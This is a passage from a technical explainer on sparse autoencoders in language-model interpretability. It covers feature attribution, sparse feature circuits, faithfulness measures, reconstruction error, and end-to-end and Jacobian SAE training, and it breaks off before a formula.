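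For ReLU neurons and an active later feature, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f'_j}{\partial f_i} = \sum_{n \text{ active}} (\mathbf{e}'_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_n)(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{d}_i).$$

Each term depends only on weights, but the set of active neurons changes with the input, and the derivative changes with it. An attribution should depend on the strength $f_i$, because a feature that isn't active can't contribute. But Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the other factor, the derivative, isn't fixed either, so it doesn't describe a general connection between the two features.

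The problem arises even in a single neuron, such as one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1.5)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of two features and each is either 0 or 1.

| $A$ | $B$ | Output | Derivative with respect to $A$ | Attribution of $A$ | Drop in output if $A$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

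When only $A$ is active, its attribution is 0, and a researcher who saw only this input would conclude that $A$ has nothing to do with the neuron. When both are active, $A$ and $B$ each have an attribution of 1. These sum to 2, but the neuron outputs only 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is the threshold that the two features had to exceed together. The derivative ignores this threshold because a small change to $A$ doesn't bring the neuron's total input near it.

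Intervening on each feature directly measures its effect accurately but doesn't show how to divide the credit between features. Setting $A$ to zero lowers the output by 0.5, and so does setting $B$ to zero. These effects add up to 1, although the neuron contributes only 0.5, because it responds to the combination and removing either feature switches it off. A single number per feature can't express this dependence.

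Averaging over inputs doesn't help much. If all four combinations of $A$ and $B$ are equally common, the average attribution of $A$ is 0.25, which isn't correct for any of the four. A researcher who sees only this average can't tell whether a feature contributes a little every time or contributes a lot only when certain other features are active.

Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example with more realistic features. A researcher wants to know what activates a feature after an MLP, and an intervention on one prompt shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames matters. A feature for English surnames might also activate the later feature, and there might be prompts where the Polish surname feature is active but the later feature isn't. The experiment on one prompt can't rule out either possibility, and testing more prompts only shows what happens on those prompts. Dunefsky and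 colleagues developed transcoders largely to find connections between features that don't depend on the input.

### Sparse feature circuits

It is still possible to trace features on particular prompts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimate effects only on prompts that exercise one behaviour, without trying to describe an MLP in general. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and later added Gemma 2 2B, using the existing Gemma Scope SAEs.

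Their graph of the model has a node for every SAE feature at every token. It also has nodes for the error terms, so together the nodes reproduce the model's activations exactly, although nobody can interpret the error nodes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$ for the behaviour. Here $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
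2. For each node, estimate how much $m$ would change on the first prompt if the node took the value it has on the second.
3. Average these effects over many pairs and keep the nodes whose effect is above a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects that pass along the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, and apply a threshold to those too.

Measuring the effects in step 2 exactly would take a separate run of the model for every node. A faster method estimates each effect as the derivative of $m$ with respect to the node's value, multiplied by the change in that value, $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m \cdot (\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})$. This takes two ordinary runs and one computation of derivatives for all nodes together.

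The estimate is an attribution like those above, and it can go wrong in the same way. For the example neuron with $A = B = 1$, it predicts that removing $A$ lowers the output by 1, but the true drop is 0.5. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over ten points between the two values. In the example, these points are $A = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. The derivative is 1 at four of them and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 0.4, much closer to the true drop. This method takes more computation, and the extra amount grows with the depth of the model.

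To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues fix every node outside it at its average value over the prompts and measure the score again. They define the circuit's faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's score, and 0 means that it adds nothing to the averages.

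They tried this on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. With neurons in place of features, explaining half the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit also destroyed the model's performance on the task.

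The comparison with neurons is somewhat biased in favor of the features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node, being a vector, can carry far more information than one neuron. When they removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits got much worse. Their "neurons" are also single coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs decompose, and these coordinates don't necessarily follow a nonlinearity as the neurons inside an MLP do. The title of a later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), suggests that the dispute about neurons isn't over.

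Marks and colleagues interpreted much less of the model's behaviour than you might infer from these scores. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they chose a threshold that gave circuits small enough to label by hand, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both Pythia and Gemma. The circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma.

The labelled circuits suggest a plausible mechanism. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number across it. But these features account for only about a fifth of the gap between the full model and the averages. The rest might come from more features using the same mechanism or from a different mechanism, and we can't tell which from the labelled circuits.

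The score is also weak evidence about the links between features. Researchers compute it by removing nodes, so a circuit with the right features and some wrong edges between them could score as well as one with the right edges.

The most convincing practical result in the paper also didn't require knowing how any feature produces another. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit on Pythia, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on a balanced set of men and women rose from 62% to 88%, while removing the same number of random features changed nothing. This is good evidence that the method finds features that matter and that people can judge what those features mean.

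Even a good circuit describes only the prompts used to build it, and averaging over those prompts can merge different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text by the behaviour it seemed to require from the model, then built a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model appeared to be doing a single thing, continuing a numbered sequence. The circuit contained general features for what comes next in a sequence, but also narrower features that respond to a new "A" by finding an earlier "A3" and help to predict 4. The researchers found both kinds by inspecting the features, but the averaged effects alone don't show which mechanism the model used on which prompts.

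### A task whose variables are already known

The difficulty could lie in the models themselves, if their features all affect one another a little. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) offer some evidence against this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved (the parallel units in a layer's attention part) and three variables that matter: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

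Makelov and colleagues used these variables to build a dictionary without training an SAE. The feature for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Three features, one per variable, then approximate any activation at the places they studied:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{other name}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated name}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}}.$$

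This is a supervised dictionary because a person chose the variables. It worked well in interventions. In the 2024 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues, swapping one feature for another, such as Mary for a different name, led the model to the same prediction as the correct activation more than 80% of the time.

They then asked how features interact inside an attention head. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can read from, and the dot product of the query and a key determines how strongly the head reads from that key's token. If the query and the key are each a sum of an average and three features, their dot product is a sum of 16 dot products, each between one part of the query and one part of the key. No neurons lie between the query and the key, so this step avoids the problems with derivatives.

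Most of these interactions were close to zero. In one layer 10 head that helps to copy the answer, the only large interactions between features linked a variable in the query to the same variable in the key. Earlier work had predicted two of them, for the repeated name and for the order of the names. The interaction for the other name was new. It was negative, which suggests that this head suppresses attention to both names and relies on their order to tell them apart. Two similar heads in layer 9 didn't show this.

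So at least some feature-to-feature connections in a real language model are sparse, given the right features. It is unclear how far this extends, because the task uses only a few sentence templates, the variables came from years of work on this one circuit, and other ways of computing the dictionary gave less sparse patterns. Makelov and colleagues also traced the query back to the outputs of earlier heads, again with sensible results, but they left the contribution of all earlier MLPs unexplained. The experiment therefore doesn't cover tracing features through MLPs, which is the hardest step for SAEs.

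The links that can be traced between features depend heavily on the dictionary. Over a wide range of settings, SAEs trained on the queries of that same layer-10 head had a matching feature for up to 85% of the "other" names but for no more than 10% of the repeated ones, apparently because the features for repeated names are slightly smaller in magnitude. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. If an SAE on the keys did the same, the single link for name order would become as many as a hundred links between unreadable features, and most of the link for the repeated name would be missing.

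## Does accurate reconstruction show that the features are faithful to the model?

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and cause only a small rise in prediction loss even if the model doesn't compute with the dictionary's features. These two results are still the usual evidence in favor of a dictionary.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

A replacement for part of a model is behaviourally faithful if the model gives nearly the same outputs with the replacement in place. It is mechanistically faithful if it reaches those outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original. For SAEs, mechanistic faithfulness would mean that the features are ones the model itself uses, and that the links between them are the ones through which the model computes.

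Inserting one SAE into a model can test only behavioural faithfulness. The later layers receive only the vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, not the features that were added to make it. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ equals $\mathbf{x}$, the model's outputs are identical whichever dictionary was used. The merged dictionary of coloured shapes passes this test perfectly, and so would a "dictionary" of individual neurons.

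| Measure | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Variance explained, L0, description score | Neither kind of faithfulness |
| Increase in prediction loss after replacement | Behavioural faithfulness, averaged over text |
| Difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities | Behavioural faithfulness, one prediction at a time |
| Score of a circuit with all other nodes fixed | Behavioural faithfulness on one task |
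| Change in output after an edit to one feature | Whether that direction has an effect, which is partial evidence about mechanism |

Inserting an SAE can change a model's predictions without changing its loss. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.01, and inserting the SAE swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". The loss is 1 bit before and after the swap. The KL divergence, which compares the full sets of probabilities and is zero only if they are identical, is about 2.7 bits.

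### A small coordinate that the model reads

Variance explained is a poor guide because the largest part of an activation need not be the part that the model uses. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero, $x_1$ with a standard deviation of 10 and $x_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's later layers read only $x_2$. A dictionary that reconstructs $x_1$ exactly and drops $x_2$ explains

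$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{100}{100.01} \approx 99.99\%$$

of the variance, and loses everything the model uses. A dictionary that keeps only $x_2$ explains 0.01% and leaves the output unchanged.

The SAE loss favours the first dictionary. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and the dictionary has one direction for each sign of each coordinate, the feature strength $f$ that minimises $(|x| - f)^2 + 0.4f$ is $|x| - 0.2$, or zero if $|x|$ is below 0.2. If $x_2$ is normally distributed, $|x_2|$ is below 0.2 about 95% of the time, so its features would almost always be inactive. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep $x_2$ on fewer than 1% of inputs. Training on the model's output would avoid this mistake.

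The loss after replacement would reveal the problem here, but not if the model rarely needed $x_2$. If losing $x_2$ raises the loss by 5 bits on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits.

### What the error term contains

In this example the error term is $(0, x_2)$, which a linear map can calculate exactly from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well linear maps predict the errors of real SAEs. They used the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000.

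They report that the maps predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length. Across SAEs, the share of variance predicted ranged from 15% to 72% for the error vector. For the squared norm, it was mostly between 70% and 95%, with lower values in the first and last few layers.

If the errors were noise unrelated to the activation, these figures would be near zero. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. They checked that shrinkage doesn't account for most of the effect. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

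The part of the error that the linear map can't predict may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for total error levels off at about 19% of the variance, of which 12 percentage points are nonlinear. If that trend continues, adding features alone won't eliminate the error.

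Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features had description scores about 5 percentage points lower. They suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. The differences are modest and were measured on the errors of only one SAE.

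*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a stronger encoder, a search algorithm that chose better feature strengths for the same dictionary. It cut total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs at neighbouring points in the model predicted at most about 10% of the total error, so dictionaries trained elsewhere already contain a little of what one SAE misses.

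### What the model does with the errors

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found in 2024 that they raise the model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies found that this gap disappears when SAE errors are compared with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Changes in most random directions seem to affect the model little, while SAE errors affect it about as much as ordinary variation between activations does.

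Average loss doesn't show what the model uses the reconstruction errors for. The circuits of Marks and colleagues are more informative because they include error nodes. Researchers who repeated the analysis of sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate" on Gemma 2 2B first found a problem with the faithfulness score. Its denominator, $m(M) - m(\varnothing)$, can be close to zero when the model barely prefers one verb form, so a few such prompts can distort the average.

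They kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct form. The score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to an average of 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others. They had chosen nodes with a faster approximation than Marks and colleagues used, so the same drop may not apply to the published circuits.

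The team then fixed the error terms of the residual stream at their average values. They did this at the last token before the verb, in all but the last two layers, and the score fell to 0.13. They suspected that the errors carried intermediate steps towards one important feature at layer 18, which represents a plural subject. To test this, they set chosen features back to their original values while leaving the errors fixed:

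- Restoring only the plural-subject feature did nothing.
- Restoring the 25 highest-ranked features at layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6.
- Restoring features at layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9.
- With layers 16 to 21 included, as few as three of the highest-ranked features brought it back to 1.

Much of the effect of the early errors therefore passes through features that later SAEs find. The model may build these features gradually over several layers, with an SAE at a single layer failing to capture the unfinished versions. Alternatively, the earlier SAEs may have missed some ordinary features. Restoring the later features would repair the output in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The work is preliminary and covers one task, but it suggests that a circuit made only of readable features can leave out steps that the answer depends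 on.

### SAEs at several layers at once

Removing the errors at many layers is a much harsher test than removing them at one. With a single SAE in place, the later layers start from a slightly wrong vector but otherwise run normally. With an SAE at every layer, the second SAE must reconstruct an activation that the model computed from the first SAE's output. The second SAE may not have been trained on such activations, and it adds its own error.

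For small errors, the total deviation from the original activation after layer $\ell$ is roughly

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell \approx J_\ell\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\ell-1} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_\ell,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the layer and its SAE together, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_\ell$ is the new error. Suppose each of 12 SAEs adds an error of size 1 and, in the worst case, all the errors point the same way. If each layer passes on the earlier deviation unchanged, the total is 12. If each layer enlarges it by 20%, the total is about 40, and if each shrinks it by 20%, the total is below 5. The result therefore depends on the model's layers as well as on how accurate each SAE is.

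The effect of reconstruction error also depends on where the SAE is. An SAE on an MLP's output changes only what that MLP adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest intact. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole stream at each token's position, so whatever it drops is lost from that position. This fits Marks and colleagues' finding that removing the residual stream's error nodes harms circuits much more than removing the other error nodes.

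*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* uses the term "compound cross-entropy loss increase" for the rise in loss when reconstructions replace the residual stream at every layer. This is a stricter behavioural test because each layer must compute its output from reconstructed features alone, with no error term to restore what the reconstruction leaves out. A small increase would show that the features carry enough information for the whole computation, but it wouldn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, since a replacement can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism.

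### A certificate for one inserted SAE

Tests of behavioural faithfulness normally report an average on some sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee for new text from the same source. They bound the original model's expected loss, $R(M)$, by way of the model with an SAE inserted at one layer. Without the corrections for limited sample size, the bound is

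$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

Here $G$ is the pool of features active in an earlier sample of text, and $R(h_G)$ is the expected loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to that pool. The term $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The term $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss this could cause.

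The original model's loss can exceed the loss with the SAE by at most the difference between them, and restricting the SAE to the pool matters only when the pool lacks a needed feature. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate all three terms on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error, so the bound holds with 95% confidence.

The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from one distribution, here 32-token stretches of English web text. It also needs a loss with a maximum, so the researchers average the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over all tokens. Finally, they keep only the 64 strongest features on each token, even for SAEs that normally use more. With 10,000 test sequences, the results in bits per token were:

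| Model and SAE layer | Loss of original model | Loss with SAE | Certified bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative, or "non-vacuous", if the bound is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is a very low bar. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the certificate passes given enough test data, even though the model with the SAE agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the agreement is 67%.

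The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B fail the test regardless of the amount of test data. The researchers followed the reconstruction errors through the later layers and found two causes. The early SAEs were less accurate to begin with, and the model amplified their errors more. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so this isn't a general rule about depth. The limit of 64 features may also have contributed, since the Llama SAE they describe normally uses 192.

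Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate covers behavioural faithfulness, not the meaning or causal role of any feature. When they moved each active feature's strength to a different, randomly chosen feature, the loss got much worse in all three models. This confirms that the reconstruction depends on which features are active, but they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret would be just as sensitive to the change.

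### Do activation scores pick out features that matter?

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity follows some behaviour, then edit those features to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how closely a feature follows a behaviour generally can't determine what effect editing the feature will have.

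In a simple case, two coordinates are always equal on natural inputs, and the output depends only on the second. Changing the first coordinate alone does nothing, but a regression of the output on it gives a slope of 1, which wrongly suggests that raising it by one unit will raise the output by one. Because the coordinates never differ on natural inputs, those inputs can't show which one the output depends on.

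Their general proof uses the same idea. For any direction along which natural activations never vary, it adds a term to the model's response that is zero on every natural activation but changes along that direction. Every score based on natural activations and outputs stays the same, but the effect of an edit along that direction can take any value.

The model's gradients supply the missing information. If $\Delta(H)$ is the edit to an activation $H$ and $F(H)$ is the output, the edit's estimated average effect is

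$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

This is an attribution of the kind that Marks and colleagues used to find circuits.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. As a baseline, they regressed the answer's log-probability on each feature's score at the last token.

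The regression greatly overstated the features' effects. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the median attribution was 3–5% of the regression slope, and the effects of small edits closely matched the attribution. When the researchers set single features to zero and the output changed, the gradient estimate gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the regression.

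That second range is worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. The regression often predicts no change because it uses only the last token, where many of the features are never active. Regressions that averaged over all tokens removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

The choice of evidence also changed which features a researcher would pick. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first by the importance test barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration. In a broader comparison across models and tasks, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution always had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets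 chosen by correlation or regression. Attribution did better than the importance test on three of the four models.

Gradient estimates failed for most features when the edits were five times as large as the feature's highest observed activation. Even a correct estimate can't rule out a merged feature like "red square".

### SAEs as descriptions of activations

The defence of SAEs as readable summaries of what activations contain still holds. On that basis, researchers can use a dictionary to search a collection of text, notice an unexpected pattern in it, or find candidate features for later experiments. Guo and colleagues likewise consider activation scores useful for finding candidates. If the model turns out not to use a candidate, researchers lose only an experiment.

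The defence doesn't cover predictions about what an edit will do, which need evidence from gradients or from the edit itself. With that evidence, a feature can be useful even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it, as in Marks and colleagues' work on the profession classifier. A claim that one feature produces another also needs evidence about the steps between them.

The defence also doesn't support claims that something is absent. A dictionary can explain 99.99% of the variance and still have no feature for the one coordinate the model uses. So a researcher who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the activations lack it, because the concept may be in the error term.

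## Can an autoencoder's training take account of the rest of the model?

Researchers can keep the SAE but change its training loss to include other parts of the model. The loss for end-to-end SAEs includes the later layers, so a feature lowers the loss only if it helps preserve the model's output. This mainly helps with behavioural faithfulness. The loss for Jacobian SAEs includes the MLP between two SAEs and penalises links between one SAE's features and the other's, which mainly helps with tracing interactions.

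### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They insert the SAE's reconstruction at one layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ with the original ones, $\mathbf{p}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{p}) + \phi \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 ,$$

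where $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence replaces the squared reconstruction error, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ no longer has to resemble $\mathbf{x}$. The model's weights stay frozen, but the error signal has to pass back through every later layer to reach the SAE.

End-to-end training no longer rewards an SAE for representing structure that the model doesn't use. In the $x^2$ example, reconstructing variation along the nine unused directions would increase the sparsity penalty without reducing the rest of the loss.

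But it doesn't help with the red square, because the merged and separate dictionaries both reconstruct that activation exactly. The KL divergence is zero for both, and the sparsity penalty is still lower for the merged one.

### The same output by a different route

Training on the output alone also creates a problem, because different activations can lead to the same output. Suppose the output depends on $u + 2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are coordinates of the residual stream that two different later layers read. If both are 1 on some input, the sum is 3. An SAE that drops $u$ and raises $v$ to 1.5 gives the same output and lowers its penalty from $2\phi$ to $1.5\phi$, but it loses a feature that the model uses.

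Braun and colleagues had this kind of risk in mind when they added a term for the activations after the SAE's layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{p}) + \phi \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{a}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}$ and $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the SAE. If the next layer leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged, its activation with the SAE is off by 1 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other, which adds a squared error of 1.25.

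The extra term is a compromise, because the residual stream also carries forward structure that the model doesn't use. Training the SAE to match later activations therefore restores some of the incentive to represent that structure. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead the SAE to learn features that are less important.

Their results on GPT-2 small suggest that the extra term is needed. A layer 6 SAE trained on the output alone had much larger errors at every later layer than an ordinary SAE with a similar effect on prediction loss. With the extra term, the errors were almost the same as for the ordinary SAE.

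Part of the problem was that the reconstructed vectors were too short. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it, so an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by shrinking its output without changing the predictions much. When the first token of each text was excluded, the output-only SAE's vectors averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 56% for the variant with the extra term and 92% for the ordinary SAE. Correcting for length made the end-to-end reconstructions much more accurate, but still less accurate than the ordinary ones.

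The output-only SAEs also learned quite different features when the random seed changed. The reported stability of end-to-end SAEs across seeds holds only for those also trained to match later activations. Many different sets of features apparently produce nearly the same output, so matching the output isn't enough to identify which set the model uses.

### Fewer features for the same loss

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 in detail. They chose these three because they increased prediction loss by similar amounts. Each SAE started with 46,080 features. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small's loss on the same text was 3.139.

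| What the loss includes | L0 | Features ever active | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both types of end-to-end SAE increased the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Enlarging the ordinary SAE's dictionary or doubling its training text barely helped, so extra computation doesn't explain the gap.

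The difference in dictionary size is less convincing, because a higher learning rate reduced the number of features in use for all three types with little loss of accuracy.

End-to-end SAEs predictably do better on prediction loss, since they were trained on something very close to it. That training also means that a feature's effect on the output is no longer the independent check that Bricken and colleagues wanted. But the size of the gap suggests that ordinary SAEs use many of their active features to represent things that hardly affect predictions.

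For example, the direction along which activations vary most in layer 10 has extreme values at the first token of a text, but its exact value hardly matters at other tokens. Replacing it there with the value from a different text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. The ordinary SAE still reproduced the direction accurately and had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from it. The SAE that matched the output and later activations had only two features in that cluster and reproduced the direction poorly except at the first token.

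Ordinary SAEs also divided some concepts more finely than end-to-end SAEs did. At layer 6, one ordinary SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the end-to-end SAE's features covered a broader range of contexts. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones.

SAEs trained to match the model's output and later activations were no less interpretable than ordinary ones, judging by description scores for about 200 features per SAE. They scored about the same as ordinary SAEs with a similar L0. Compared with ordinary SAEs that had a similar effect on prediction loss, they scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

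### Training costs and a short fine-tune

On GPT-2 small, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE took 4 hours and 45 minutes to train on one A100 GPU, and each end-to-end type took about 11 hours and 20 minutes.

The gap can be much larger when a team trains several SAEs, because end-to-end training can't reuse a store of shuffled activations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of six SAEs at a middle layer, where running the language model could take up to 48 times as much computation as usual. A factor of four comes from extra passes through the model, two from running it to the last layer instead of stopping halfway, and six from repeating the work for each SAE. Total training time rises by a smaller factor, since training the SAEs themselves also takes time.

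Karvonen found that most of this work may be unnecessary. He trained TopK SAEs in the ordinary way for 475 million tokens and then used a combined loss for the last 25 million:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

He resets $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms are equal. Otherwise he would have to tune their balance by hand, and the ratio between them varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer.

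The fine-tune reduced the SAE's effect on prediction loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs he trained on both terms throughout, and took about half as long to train. At the sparsest setting, $k = 20$, however, the fine-tune did worse and hadn't fully converged. His full end-to-end runs also train on the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so they differ slightly from Braun and colleagues' method.

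The improvement also seems to come from a fairly simple correction. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights, restricted to rank-2 matrices, gave more than half of the benefit. Adding a small learned correction to the output of an unchanged SAE gave about 60%. Combining such a correction with the fine-tune added little, so the methods were probably fixing the same error. This makes it harder to argue from prediction loss alone that ordinary SAEs have learned the wrong features.

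Full end-to-end training seems to produce different features. Karvonen's fully trained SAEs had similar prediction losses to the fine-tuned ones but scored lower on several tests in SAEBench, an SAE benchmark. One test checks whether editing features can change a single fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. Fine-tuning had mixed results. With ReLU SAEs, it improved the scores for editing facts and finding labelled concepts, but made it harder to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. With TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

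Karvonen suggests that the lower scores may come from training on neighbouring tokens together instead of shuffling them. Increasing the batch size from 2 sequences to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference, which is weak evidence against this explanation. He also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to the model's own computation but harder to interpret. SAEBench scores can't settle this, because they mostly measure how well features match human concepts.

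### A penalty on links through an MLP

An end-to-end loss doesn't include the links between features. An SAE could have only 30 active features, each affecting every active feature at the next layer, and those links would not increase its loss.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and one on its output $\mathbf{y}$. If $f_i$ is the strength of an input feature and $f'_j$ that of an output feature, the loss is

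$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f'_j}{\partial f_i}\right| .$$

MSE is the mean squared error. To get the derivatives, Farnik and colleagues decode the input features, run the MLP on the result, and encode its output with the second SAE. If $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two separate ordinary SAEs.

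With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. TopK reduces this to at most $k^2$ nonzero entries per token, or 1,024 when $k = 32$. The entries for inactive output features are normally zero already. Those for inactive input features may not be, because increasing such a feature slightly would still change the decoded vector. Farnik and colleagues therefore apply TopK to the input strengths a second time, just before decoding. This doesn't change the strengths, because only $k$ of them are nonzero, but it removes any tiny addition to an inactive feature, so the derivatives with respect to that feature are also zero.

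Farnik and colleagues also worked out a formula for these entries, which avoids a separate backward pass for each output feature:

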